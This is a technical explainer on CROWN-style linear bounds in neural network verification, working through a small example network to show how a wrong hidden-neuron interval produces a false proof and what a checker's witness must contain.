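# Re-checking CROWN-style linear bounds and the intermediate neuron bounds they depend on

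## How CROWN computes a bound and where hidden-neuron intervals enter

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that proves statements about a trained network for every input in a stated region, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. A typical statement is that changing each pixel of a given picture by at most ε does not alter an image classifier's predicted label. Other statements concern the stability of a robot controller or the advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

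CROWN is one of the standard algorithms inside verifiers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* as a fast way to bound a network's output. CROWN encloses each activation function, the nonlinear step inside a neuron, between two straight lines. The network's output then lies between two linear functions of its input, whose extreme values are easy to calculate. But some of the lines are correct only while the value entering the neuron stays inside a certain interval. CROWN also computes that interval, using lines from earlier layers.

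### What a verifier proves, and why its answer needs a check

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the task as proving F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, a region that sets a lower and an upper limit on every input coordinate. For classifier robustness, F is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and each rival requires a separate proof. The verifier computes a number that F never falls below anywhere in the box. A positive number proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive, because F may be positive everywhere and the calculation too coarse to show it. A bound is sound if it holds for every input in the region, and tight if it lies close to the true extreme value.

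A reported violation is easier for an outsider to confirm than a reported proof. A verifier that reports a violation can output the offending input for anyone to run through the network, while one that reports a proof usually outputs only a single word. The rules of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, reflect this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A tool that reports a proof does not have to provide comparable evidence.

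There are good reasons to re-check a verifier's answers. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds gradient-based optimization, a search over subproblems, cutting planes and, for smaller networks, an integer-programming formulation to the original algorithm, and for certain benchmarks it needs the commercial solver Gurobi. It runs on graphics processors in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, whereas the theorems behind it concern exact real numbers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, took its developers two months to produce with the coding agent Claude Code. None of this shows that a particular answer is wrong, but it makes it unlikely that a user will establish whether an answer is right by reading the source code. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample.

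One remedy is to separate searching from checking. The *producer* is the untrusted verifier that searches for bounds and writes a *witness*, the data others can use to confirm its result. The *checker* is a small trusted program that reads the witness and accepts or rejects it. The producer may use any heuristic and may have bugs, but a correct checker will still reject any false claim. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to CROWN in a cryptographic setting, where the owner of a network wants to prove its robustness while keeping its weights secret. The owner runs CROWN as usual, then proves that the results satisfy a smaller set of constraints. Cryptographers call the producer the "prover" and the checker the "verifier", whereas in the rest of this field the verifier is the program that searches. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs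 of "no counterexample exists" as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### The network and its relaxation lines

A feed-forward network with m layers computes, for k = 1, …, m,

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾),

where h⁽⁰⁾ = x is the input, W⁽ᵏ⁾ a matrix of weights, b⁽ᵏ⁾ a vector of biases, and ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) acts on each entry separately. The last layer omits the ReLU, so the output is z⁽ᵐ⁾. Any property that is linear in the outputs can merge into the last weight matrix. It is therefore enough to consider a single output y and the claim y > 0.

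A network small enough to follow by hand will serve as the running example. Its input is one number x in [-1, 1], and it computes

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(-x), z = h1 + h2 - 0.5, h3 = ReLU(z), y = c - h3.

Let c = 0.6 for now. Since h1 + h2 = |x|, the true range of z is [-0.5, 0.5], h3 is at most 0.5, and y is at least 0.1, so the property y > 0 holds. A verifier that doesn't use the identity h1 + h2 = |x| may or may not be able to prove it.

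Each neuron needs a *pre-activation interval* [l, u], which many papers call an intermediate bound. Its endpoints are lower and upper limits on the value z entering the neuron's activation function, valid for every input in the region. The signs of l and u determine which straight lines, called *relaxation lines*, CROWN places below and above the ReLU over that interval.

| State of the neuron | Interval | Lower line | Upper line |
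|---|---|---|---|
| stable, inactive | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stable, active | l ≥ 0 | z | z |
| unstable | l < 0 < u | αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | u(z - l)/(u - l) |

For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the function, so the relaxation is exact. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the *chord* through (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable *slope* α.

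The lower lines in this table lie at or below the ReLU for every z, whatever l and u are. The upper lines are guaranteed to lie at or above it only for z in [l, u], so they depend on that interval being correct. For example, the chord for [-0.5, 0.5] is 0.5z + 0.25, which equals 0.75 at z = 1, where the ReLU equals 1.

The slope α can be chosen freely. Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the function. They compared this adaptive rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the chord. The adaptive rule certified perturbations 19 to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin did on two fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs.

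### The backward pass

To bound a *target neuron*, meaning whichever neuron or output expression is of interest at the moment, CROWN starts at the target and works towards the input. This *backward pass* rewrites the target as a linear function of ever earlier layers. Call the target t and suppose the aim is a lower bound. The pass maintains a row of coefficients a and a constant d such that

t ≥ a·h⁽ʲ⁾ + d for every input in the region.

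At the start, j is the layer just below the target, a is the target's row of weights, d is its bias, and the two sides are equal.

Now the pass has to cross the ReLUs of layer j. Write the lower line of each neuron there as λz and the upper line as μz + ρ. For an unstable neuron, λ = α, μ = u/(u - l) and ρ = -ul/(u - l); for an active one λ = μ = 1 and ρ = 0; for an inactive one all three are zero. Then split the coefficients by sign into a⁺ = max(a, 0) and a⁻ = min(a, 0). Where a coefficient is positive, replacing the neuron by its lower line can only decrease the right-hand side, which keeps the inequality true. Where a coefficient is negative, the inequality flips, and the upper line takes over. The updates, in this order, are

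d ← d + a⁻·ρ

a ← a⁺λ + a⁻μ (entry by entry),

after which t ≥ a·z⁽ʲ⁾ + d. The next step substitutes the linear layer z⁽ʲ⁾ = W⁽ʲ⁾h⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾:

d ← d + a·b⁽ʲ⁾

a ← aW⁽ʲ⁾.

The inequality now refers to h⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, and the two steps repeat until only the input x remains. *Concretization* then turns the linear function into a number. Over a box with lower corner p and upper corner q, the smallest value of a·x + d is

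a⁺·p + a⁻·q + d,

because each positive coefficient does most damage at the lower limit of its input and each negative one at the upper limit. For an upper bound on t, the lower and upper lines trade places, and so do the corners p and q.

In exact arithmetic, all the slack in the bound comes from the ReLU step, through the slopes and intervals it uses. The substitution is exact, and so is concretizing a given linear function over a box.

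In the example network, the values entering h1 and h2 are x and -x, each with interval [-1, 1]. Their chords are 0.5x + 0.5 and -0.5x + 0.5. For an upper bound on z = h1 + h2 - 0.5 both coefficients are positive, so both neurons take their chords:

z ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) + (-0.5x + 0.5) - 0.5 = 0.5.

For the lower bound, the adaptive rule sets both slopes to 1, so z ≥ x - x - 0.5 = -0.5. The computed interval is [-0.5, 0.5], exactly the true range. The main advantage of working backwards with symbols is that the pass preserves the dependence of h1 and h2 on the same input, so x cancels before concretization in both calculations.

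The output comes next. In y = 0.6 - h3 the coefficient of h3 is negative, so h3 takes its upper line, the chord 0.5z + 0.25 over the interval just computed. This gives y ≥ 0.35 - 0.5z. Substituting for z yields y ≥ 0.6 - 0.5h1 - 0.5h2, and two more negative coefficients call for two more chords:

y ≥ 0.6 - 0.5(0.5x + 0.5) - 0.5(-0.5x + 0.5) = 0.1.

The bound is positive, which proves the property.

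### Where the intervals come from

The last calculation needed the interval for z, which depended on the intervals for x and -x. The same holds at any depth. The lines of layer k depend on the intervals of layer k, and a backward pass from layer k to the input uses the lines of every layer before it. CROWN therefore has an outer loop that runs forwards, from layer 1 to layer m, and the passes inside it run backwards. It runs two passes for every hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, before it bounds the output. Zhang and colleagues give the total amount of computation as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons. A final bound's *bound chain* is the list, in layer order, of all the pre-activation intervals it depends on. In the example network, the chain consists of the intervals for x, -x and z.

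The backward pass can use any sound intervals, not only those computed by CROWN. Verifiers usually obtain them in three ways.

**Interval bound propagation (IBP)** is the cheapest. It pushes intervals forward through the network, layer by layer, and treats the neurons of a layer as if each could take any value in its interval independently of the others. If the entries of h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ lie between the vectors r and s, the limits for layer k are

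l = W⁺r + W⁻s + b, u = W⁺s + W⁻r + b,

with W⁺ and W⁻ the positive and negative parts of the weight matrix. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. In the example network, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1], so IBP puts z in [-0.5, 1.5]. The upper limit is unreachable, since it would require x to be 1 and -1 at once, but IBP keeps no record of how the neurons depend on one another.

Feed that interval into the backward pass for y and leave everything else as it was. The chord of h3 now runs from (-0.5, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), which makes it 0.75z + 0.375. The same substitutions give y ≥ 0.6 - 0.75(h1 + h2), and since the two chords of the first layer add up to 1, the final bound is y ≥ -0.15. The verifier has to answer "unknown" on a property that is true. The cause is visible at z = 0.5, the largest value z ever takes: the chord from IBP has height 0.75 there, and the chord from CROWN has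 height 0.5. (Using IBP all the way to the output, with no backward pass at all, would be far worse, at y ≥ -0.9.)

Both intervals for z are sound, and so are both bounds on y, but only CROWN's interval is tight enough to prove this property. The tightness needed depends on the property. The proof succeeds for any c above 0.75 with IBP's interval and for any c above 0.5 with CROWN's, and no method could improve on 0.5. IBP's interval takes less computation and would have been enough at c = 0.8.

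**Recursive CROWN** is the procedure used in the worked example. It treats each hidden neuron in turn as the output and runs a separate backward pass to compute that neuron's interval. Li and colleagues describe this as both the simplest and the tightest way to obtain the intervals, but it is the tightest only for a given choice of slopes.

**Optimized α-CROWN** treats the slopes as variables. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to every α, takes a step that improves the bound, moves any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint, and repeats. Every slope in that range gives a sound bound, so the optimization can stop at any time without proof that the slopes are the best.

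The example network shows the effect on intervals if the first-layer slopes are left free. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for h1 and h2, the backward pass gives z ≥ (α₁ - α₂)x - 0.5, and concretization gives a lower limit of -0.5 - |α₁ - α₂|. Starting at α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 would put z in [-1.5, 0.5]. Gradient steps on the lower limit push the two slopes together and recover -0.5. The bound on y is 0.1 either way, because the chord still passes through (0.5, 0.5) and y is smallest there. In a bigger network, the final bound may depend on these slopes, because a later layer may combine many neurons with mixed signs, and then both ends of an interval matter.

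Xu and colleagues attribute much of the method's strength to this indirect route. The usual comparison is with a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints that a general-purpose solver can solve exactly. It can impose both extreme lower lines of a ReLU (α = 0 and α = 1) and the chord at once. While the intervals stay fixed, the best slopes only match the linear program's bound. But α-CROWN also updates the intervals. Better slopes in early layers tighten the intervals of later layers, which moves the chords closer to the ReLU, and the bound can then become tighter than the one the linear program achieved with the old intervals. The linear program cannot also optimize the intervals, because treating l and u as variables would make it nonlinear.

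In an illustrative run of 200 iterations, the optimized bound started well below the linear program's bound and soon passed it. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt the linear program with the optimized intervals, its bound was slightly higher again. One run is weak evidence for how large the effect is in general, but here the same solver gave a clearly better bound once it had better intervals.

The optimization also multiplies the number of slopes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that each hidden neuron's interval comes from its own minimization, with an independent set of slopes, so a single ReLU can have different lower lines in the passes for different targets. For L layers of d neurons, this makes on the order of L²d² variables. They found that too many to optimize efficiently, so they let the neurons of a layer share slopes, which reduces the number to the order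 of L²d.

Producers also combine hidden-neuron intervals from different methods. For some small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues used 80 percent of the time budget to compute these intervals by mixed integer programming, which is exact but slow, before the main search began. An interval that a producer stores may therefore have come from a method far more elaborate than CROWN, even when the final backward pass is plain CROWN.

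### CROWN among current verifiers

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019. It does nearly the same calculation as CROWN but is based on abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing computer programs. It too bounds each activation function with one line below and one above, then substitutes backwards to the input. Xu and colleagues class both as backward-mode methods, and Wang and colleagues give them a single column in their results. Most of what applies to CROWN's intervals also applies to DeepPoly's.

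The leading verification tools are built on these bounds. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, and it won again in 2026. In the 2026 regular track, it scored 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck, which also optimizes ReLU slopes in the style of α-CROWN, scored 2,278.6, and PyRAT, which relies on a different kind of enclosure called a zonotope, scored 1,813.6. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN took all 600 available points and Vibecheck took 574.

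These tools do much more than run backward passes. When a bound is negative, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases, for instance by assuming that an unstable neuron is active in one and inactive in the other, and adds the assumption to the bound through a non-negative multiplier β. The 2026 entry SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, gives a rough idea of what backward passes can prove alone. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and then stops. In the regular track it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of that gap is due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

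## How one wrong interval produces a false certificate

CROWN's final bound holds if every pre-activation interval it depends on holds. If one of those intervals is too narrow, the final bound can be false even if every remaining step is correct.

The example network shows this when c is lowered to 0.4. The property y > 0 is then false, since x = 1 gives z = 0.5, h3 = 0.5 and y = -0.1. It fails wherever |x| ≥ 0.9, which is a tenth of the input region.

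### A false proof without an arithmetic error

Suppose the producer's witness gives the interval for z as [-0.5, 0.2]. The lower limit is right, but the upper limit should be 0.5. The chord of h3 now runs from (-0.5, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), so its slope is 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 and its equation is (2/7)z + 1/7. In y = 0.4 - h3 the coefficient of h3 is negative, so h3 takes this chord:

y ≥ 0.4 - 1/7 - (2/7)z = 0.4 - (2/7)(h1 + h2).

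Both remaining coefficients are negative as well, and the two first-layer chords add up to 1. The result is

y ≥ 0.4 - 2/7 ≈ 0.114.

The bound is positive, so the verifier reports a proof. A checker that repeats only this last backward pass, using the stored intervals, gets the same 0.114 and accepts. To catch the error, the checker would have to recompute the interval for z from the first layer, which gives an upper limit of 0.5. With that limit, the same pass gives y ≥ -0.1, and -0.1 is the true minimum of y.

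A false upper limit does not always produce a false certificate. For a stored limit u, the final bound is 0.4 - u/(u + 0.5), which is positive only when u is below 1/3. A limit of 0.4 would also be false, like 0.2, but the verifier would still return "unknown".

IBP's wide interval only loosened the bound, but an interval that is too narrow lowers the chord and raises the bound on y. The verifier then proves more properties and returns "unknown" less often, so the bug looks like an improvement, and anyone judging the verifier by its success rate would have no reason to investigate.

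### Which lines depend on the interval

For a ReLU, only the upper line's validity depends on the interval, because the lower line αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, is valid for every z. This holds even when the producer wrongly treats a neuron as stable, since the lower line is then z (α = 1) or 0 (α = 0). But the upper line z fails if a neuron treated as active can receive a negative value, and the upper line 0 fails if a neuron treated as inactive can receive a positive one.

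In a pass for a lower bound, neurons with positive coefficients take their lower lines, so their intervals can be arbitrarily wrong without making the bound unsound. For example, if the property were h3 + 0.1 > 0, h3 would take its lower line and the bound would be sound despite the false interval for z.

The same rule applies to each end of each hidden interval. In the example network, the lower limit of z comes from the lower lines of h1 and h2, so it is sound whatever intervals the witness gives for x and -x. The upper limit comes from the chords of h1 and h2, so its soundness depends on both intervals being correct.

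A checker can skip few intervals when a later step needs both ends of a neuron's interval. The passes for the lower and upper limits start from the same weights but use opposite lines, so every neuron in the layer just below with a non-zero weight uses its upper line in one of the two passes. Further down, the coefficient signs that determine which line is used also depend on the slopes and chords in between, so they are known only after the pass has run.

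Other activation functions offer less protection against a wrong interval. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, stays between 0 and 1, but any line with a non-zero slope eventually rises above 1 in one direction and falls below 0 in the other, so no sloped line stays on one side of the sigmoid for every z. Sloped lower lines therefore depend on the interval too, and a wrong interval can invalidate the bound whatever the sign of the neuron's coefficient.

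### How large the error can be

The chord is s(z - l), with slope s = u/(u - l). If the true value is z = u + δ, with δ > 0, the chord has height u + sδ while the ReLU equals u + δ, so the chord is too low by δ(1 - s). If the true value is z = l - δ, the chord has height -sδ while the ReLU equals 0, so the chord is too low by sδ. If a neuron is wrongly treated as stable, the error is the full distance by which z crosses zero.

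| Stored interval | Upper line | True value | Line too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| l < 0 < u | s(z - l) | u + δ | δ(1 - s) |
| l < 0 < u | s(z - l) | l - δ | sδ |
| l ≥ 0, "active" | z | -δ | δ |
| u ≤ 0, "inactive" | 0 | δ | δ |

For a neuron whose interval is mostly negative, s is close to 0, so an upper limit that is too low causes an error of almost the full δ, while a lower limit that is too high causes almost none. For a mostly positive interval, the reverse is true.

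The backward pass multiplies each shortfall by the coefficient of the neuron concerned. Write B for the final lower bound, aᵢ for the coefficient of neuron i when the pass crosses it, and eᵢ(x) for the amount by which its upper line is too low at input x. Then, for every x in the region,

y(x) ≥ B - Σ |aᵢ| eᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over all neurons that took their upper lines. If every interval is correct, the sum is zero and B is sound.

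In the example, at x = 1, δ = 0.3, s = 2/7 and the coefficient is -1, so the sum is 0.3 × 5/7 ≈ 0.214. This equals the gap between the false bound of 0.114 and the true output of -0.1.

Errors can also spread from one interval to the next. Suppose the witness gives [-1, 0.5] for both x and -x, where [-1, 1] is correct. The first-layer chords become (x + 1)/3 and (1 - x)/3, which add up to 2/3 instead of 1. The backward pass for z then gives an upper limit of 2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6. This limit is correct given the stored first-layer intervals, so a checker that recomputed only the interval for z would accept it. The chord of h3 now has slope 1/4, and the final bound is 0.4 - 1/6 ≈ 0.233, even further from the truth than before. At x = 1, the chord of h3 contributes 1/4 to the error. The chord of h1 is too low by 1/3 and has coefficient -1/4, so it contributes another 1/12. The total is 1/3, which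 again equals the gap between the final bound and the true minimum.

The sum is an upper limit on the error in the final bound, and the actual error can be zero. If only the interval for x is wrong and both lower slopes are 0, the final bound is still correct, at -0.1. Concretization evaluates the bound at the worst input, here x = -1, where the faulty chord happens to be accurate. A correct final bound therefore does not show that the intervals used to compute it are correct.

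### Wrong verdicts in competitions

Verifiers do give wrong answers in practice, but the published record says little about how often a hidden interval is to blame. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The organizers publish a count for each tool, which combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples. For 2025 there are two counts, because Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, scored the tools twice. One scoring required counterexamples to violate the property exactly, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. These are the regular-track counts, with a dash for tools that did not enter:

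| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Agate received the most penalties, but they have little to do with false proofs. Its developer reported that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output made them invalid. Agate received 661 penalties on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark where the best tools found 662 violated properties.

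SobolBox comes closer to the failure in the example. It estimates the range of the network's output by sampling and optimization, so the estimate can be narrower than the true range. In the example, the range that is too narrow is that of a hidden neuron. According to Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox's developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound".

For most of the other penalties, the organizers give the number but not the cause. α,β-CROWN received its single penalty on a benchmark designed to catch false proofs. Five tools, including α,β-CROWN, each received credit for 14 proofs on the benchmark's 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the remaining 46. It was penalized on the last instance, but the published table does not show whether it reported a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

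That benchmark follows the design that Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) used in *SoundnessBench*. They wanted to study hard instances, where one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, so they trained networks to contain known counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random perturbation within the permitted region and a random wrong label. One part of the training objective pushed the network to give that label at that point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the counterexample easy to find. The other part trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else. These aims conflict, and training struggled to converge until they reused attack perturbations from several recent rounds.

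They then discarded any counterexample that a stronger attack could find. They also mixed in ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every property was false. The finished set has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

Zhou and colleagues also describe the case that best shows why such a test is necessary. In 2023, the Marabou team's tool reported a proof for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant had a counterexample for any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with how the tool used an external solver, not because of a wrong interval.

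The same benchmark was still in use in 2026, when ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT received full marks and no penalty. ACT may be better at these networks, but the competition's results can't confirm that. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound results.

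Even planted counterexamples do not always show whether a proof is wrong. In 2025, α,β-CROWN received credit for finding counterexamples to all 50 instances of the soundness benchmark, but under the exact scoring, NeuralSAT also earned points for "proving" 12 of them and CORA for "proving" 18. The scoring with the tolerance penalized all 30 of those proofs. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a network can give slightly different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so a counterexample that violates the property during the search may not violate it when the organizers replay it.

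A tolerance creates the opposite problem. It slightly relaxes the property being checked, so a correct proof may look wrong. As a compromise, the 2026 rules give full points for a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output, but no longer count it against tools that reported a proof.

Rounding can also make proofs unsound. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which several leading verifiers gave unsound results, and it proposes a solver that accounts for rounding errors at every step. Rounding can make a hidden interval too narrow as well. By the error formula, if 10,000 neurons have coefficients of size 1 and limits that are wrong by 10⁻⁷, the final bound is off by at most 0.001, which matters only when the bound is already very close to zero.

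None of the causes named so far is a wrong interval for a hidden neuron. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because most of the penalties have no published cause and a too-narrow interval is easy to overlook. Running sampled inputs through the network and comparing the hidden values with the computed bounds can catch some of these errors, and ACT does this to detect bugs in verifiers. In the example, 30 percent of inputs give z > 0.2, so a few samples would probably refute the false interval, though sampling can't prove that an interval is correct.

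### Intervals estimated by sampling

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) deliberately accept this limitation in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. Their method, PT-LiRPA, replaces proved hidden intervals with sampled ones. It draws random inputs from the region, uses the values they produce at each hidden neuron to estimate its interval, and passes these intervals to an ordinary LiRPA calculation (LiRPA is a collective name for CROWN and related methods). The relaxation lines and the backward pass stay the same, but the result holds only with a stated confidence.

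The first guarantee uses Samuel Wilks's result on tolerance limits. With probability ψ, at most a fraction 1 - R of further inputs will fall outside the sampled limits, and the required number of samples follows from ψ and R. For a single limit, the chance that n independent samples all miss the most extreme fraction 1 - R is Rⁿ, so n must be large enough to make Rⁿ at most 1 - ψ. With R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, that takes 4,603 samples, whatever the size of the network.

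This limits how often a value falls outside the interval but not how far outside it falls, and the error formula shows that this distance, δ, damages the bound. Marzari and colleagues recognize this weakness and add two results to bound the gap between the sampled minimum and the true one. Both results are based on extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations.

On the example network, sampling could give the interval [-0.49, 0.49] for z. The chord then has slope 0.5, and the final bound is y ≥ c - 0.495, but the true minimum is c - 0.5. The method would falsely prove the property for any c with 0.495 < c ≤ 0.5. At c = 0.497, the property fails for only 0.3 percent of inputs.

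Whether that is acceptable depends on what the proof is for. Marzari and colleagues argue that worst-case verification scales poorly and is often too conservative. It rejects an entire region for a single bad input, such as a one-pixel change, just as it would for a large unsafe area. They present PT-LiRPA as a complement to formal proof, for difficult cases where formal tools give no answer. This is reasonable when inputs arise more or less at random. It is much less reassuring against an attacker, who looks for the rare inputs that sampling tends to miss, like the counterexamples in SoundnessBench, which are rare by design.

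On networks for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, PT-LiRPA certified, with at least 99 percent confidence, perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as those certified by PROVEN and 2.26 times as large as those certified by randomized smoothing, two earlier probabilistic methods. Compared with worst-case methods such as CROWN and α-CROWN, the factor was up to 3.62. PT-LiRPA also gave answers on competition instances that leading formal verifiers had left undecided. However, narrower intervals raise the bound whether or not they are correct, so the 3.62 may partly reflect slack in CROWN's intervals and partly PT-LiRPA intervals that exclude values the samples missed.

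VNN-COMP has no separate category for probabilistic results. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, includes a mode for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, under the exact scoring, NNV came first on a benchmark of image classifiers with 190 proofs out of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN had 100. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs became penalties and NNV fell to last place. Its developers do not say which benchmarks used the probabilistic mode, so the 19 penalties may have another cause.

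## What the witness must contain and how large it is

A checker that repeats only the last backward pass accepts the false interval [-0.5, 0.2] for z. The witness must therefore also help the checker confirm the hidden intervals, and a producer can store more or less data for that purpose. The checker must get the network, the input region and the property from a source it trusts, not from the witness. Otherwise, a producer could supply its own copies and prove the property for a different network.

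### Four designs

| Witness contains | What acceptance establishes | What the checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| final bounds only | the bound, if the checker's own run reaches it | everything, including its own slopes |
| slopes | the bound the checker computed itself | all intervals, in layer order, then the bound |
| slopes and intervals | every stored interval and the final bound | the same backward passes, in any order |
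| slopes, intervals and coefficient matrices | every stored interval and the final bound | a test of each stored matrix |

If the witness contains only final bounds, then for the example network at c = 0.6 it is the single number 0.1. The checker can run CROWN with slopes of its own choosing. If the result reaches 0.1, the claim is proved, but the same run would have proved it without the witness. If the result falls short, the claim could be false, or it could be true but need better slopes. TorchLean, a neural-network library for the proof assistant Lean, has one file format that stores only final bounds.

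The checker tests only that each slope α lies between 0 and 1, then computes everything else itself, from the first layer to the output. Any slope in that range gives a valid bound, so a buggy or dishonest producer can make the result weak but not wrong. However, the checker can obtain only bounds that CROWN can reach. It can't use intervals from mixed integer programming, for example, because there may be no slopes that reproduce them. If its bound is lower than the producer's, the checker also can't find where the two calculations diverged.

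The checker recomputes each interval from the stored slopes and applies the *containment test*, which accepts a stored interval only if it contains the recomputed one. A failed test identifies a particular neuron. Storing the intervals also lets the checker work on all layers at once, because the pass for a neuron in layer 3 can use the stored intervals of layers 1 and 2 before the checker has confirmed them, as long as every test passes in the end.

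The witness doesn't need to include coefficient matrices, because the checker can compute them from the weights, slopes and intervals. Including them can save time, because there are faster ways to test a stored matrix product than to repeat the multiplication.

The transcript that Zhong and colleagues build for their cryptographic proof is much fuller. For each layer, it holds the intervals, the relaxation lines, the linear bounds in terms of the input, and every intermediate matrix and constant of the backward passes. It also holds separate copies of the positive and negative parts of those matrices, and a scaling factor for each value because the cryptography works with integers. The proof must cover each elementary operation without revealing the weights. An ordinary checker has the weights and doesn't need most of this.

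The checker can compute a ReLU's relaxation lines from l, u and α, so the witness can leave them out. The original CROWN code, in the file *bound crown*, stores two slopes and two intercepts per neuron for these lines, but in a witness they would only be more numbers to test. For a sigmoid, storing the lines makes more sense because CROWN finds them by an iterative search. Zhong and colleagues show that a checker can check such a line by testing at most four points: the two ends of the interval and the points where the curve is parallel to the line.

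### Why the slopes for hidden neurons belong in the witness

The witness must contain the slopes used to bound the intermediate neurons, as well as the intervals and the slopes of the final pass, even though only the final bound proves the property. In the example network, the true interval for z is [-0.5, 0.5], and a backward pass with equal slopes for h1 and h2 confirms it. If the checker uses slopes 1 and 0 instead, it computes [-1.5, 0.5], which does not fit inside the stored interval, so it rejects a true interval.

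Instead of listing the slopes, a producer could name the rule it used to choose them. auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, lists five such rules for unstable ReLUs in its *Bound Options*, with the adaptive rule as the default. But for this to work, the producer and the checker have to apply the rule to exactly the same numbers. In the example network, h1 and h2 both lie on the adaptive rule's threshold, u = |l|. Suppose the producer rounds the interval for -x to [-1.001, 1] and leaves the one for x at [-1, 1]. The rule now gives h1 slope 1 and h2 slope 0, and the lower limit of z drops from -0.5 to -1.5.

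*Bound Options* describes the adaptive rule as setting the lower slope to 1 when the chord's slope is greater than 1, and to 0 otherwise. For an unstable neuron the chord's slope u/(u - l) is always below 1, so a checker written from this description would set every lower slope to 0. The rule of Zhang and colleagues compares u with |l|, which corresponds to a threshold of one half on the chord's slope.

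Wrong slopes for z do not affect the final bound in the example network, but they do in a slightly larger one. Add a neuron h4 = ReLU(-z) and let the output be y = 0.6 - h3 - h4. This equals 0.6 - |z| and is at least 0.1. With the interval [-0.5, 0.5] for z, the chords of h3 and h4 add up to 0.5, and the bound is exactly 0.1. With [-1.5, 0.5], the chords are 0.25z + 0.375 and -0.75z + 0.375, so

y ≥ 0.5z - 0.15.

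Even the best slopes in the final pass give only z ≥ -0.5 at this point, so the bound is -0.4 and the proof fails. The final pass can't make up for bad slopes in the pass that computed the interval.

The stored slopes also have to match the stored limits, which is not guaranteed. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a C++ implementation of α-CROWN in which hidden intervals can only tighten during the optimization. After many steps, the two limits of one neuron may come from different steps, and the final slopes may reproduce neither. The producer can save a copy of the relevant slopes whenever a limit improves, or compute all intervals once more with the final slopes and store those intervals, even if some are slightly wider.

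### How verifiers store slopes

In the α-CROWN of Xu and colleagues, each unstable neuron has one slope, which every backward pass through the neuron uses, whatever the target. Wang and colleagues start with one set of slopes for each target neuron's lower limit and another for its upper limit, then share them within a layer. This still leaves more slopes than in Xu and colleagues' method, and Wang and colleagues report tighter bounds as a result.

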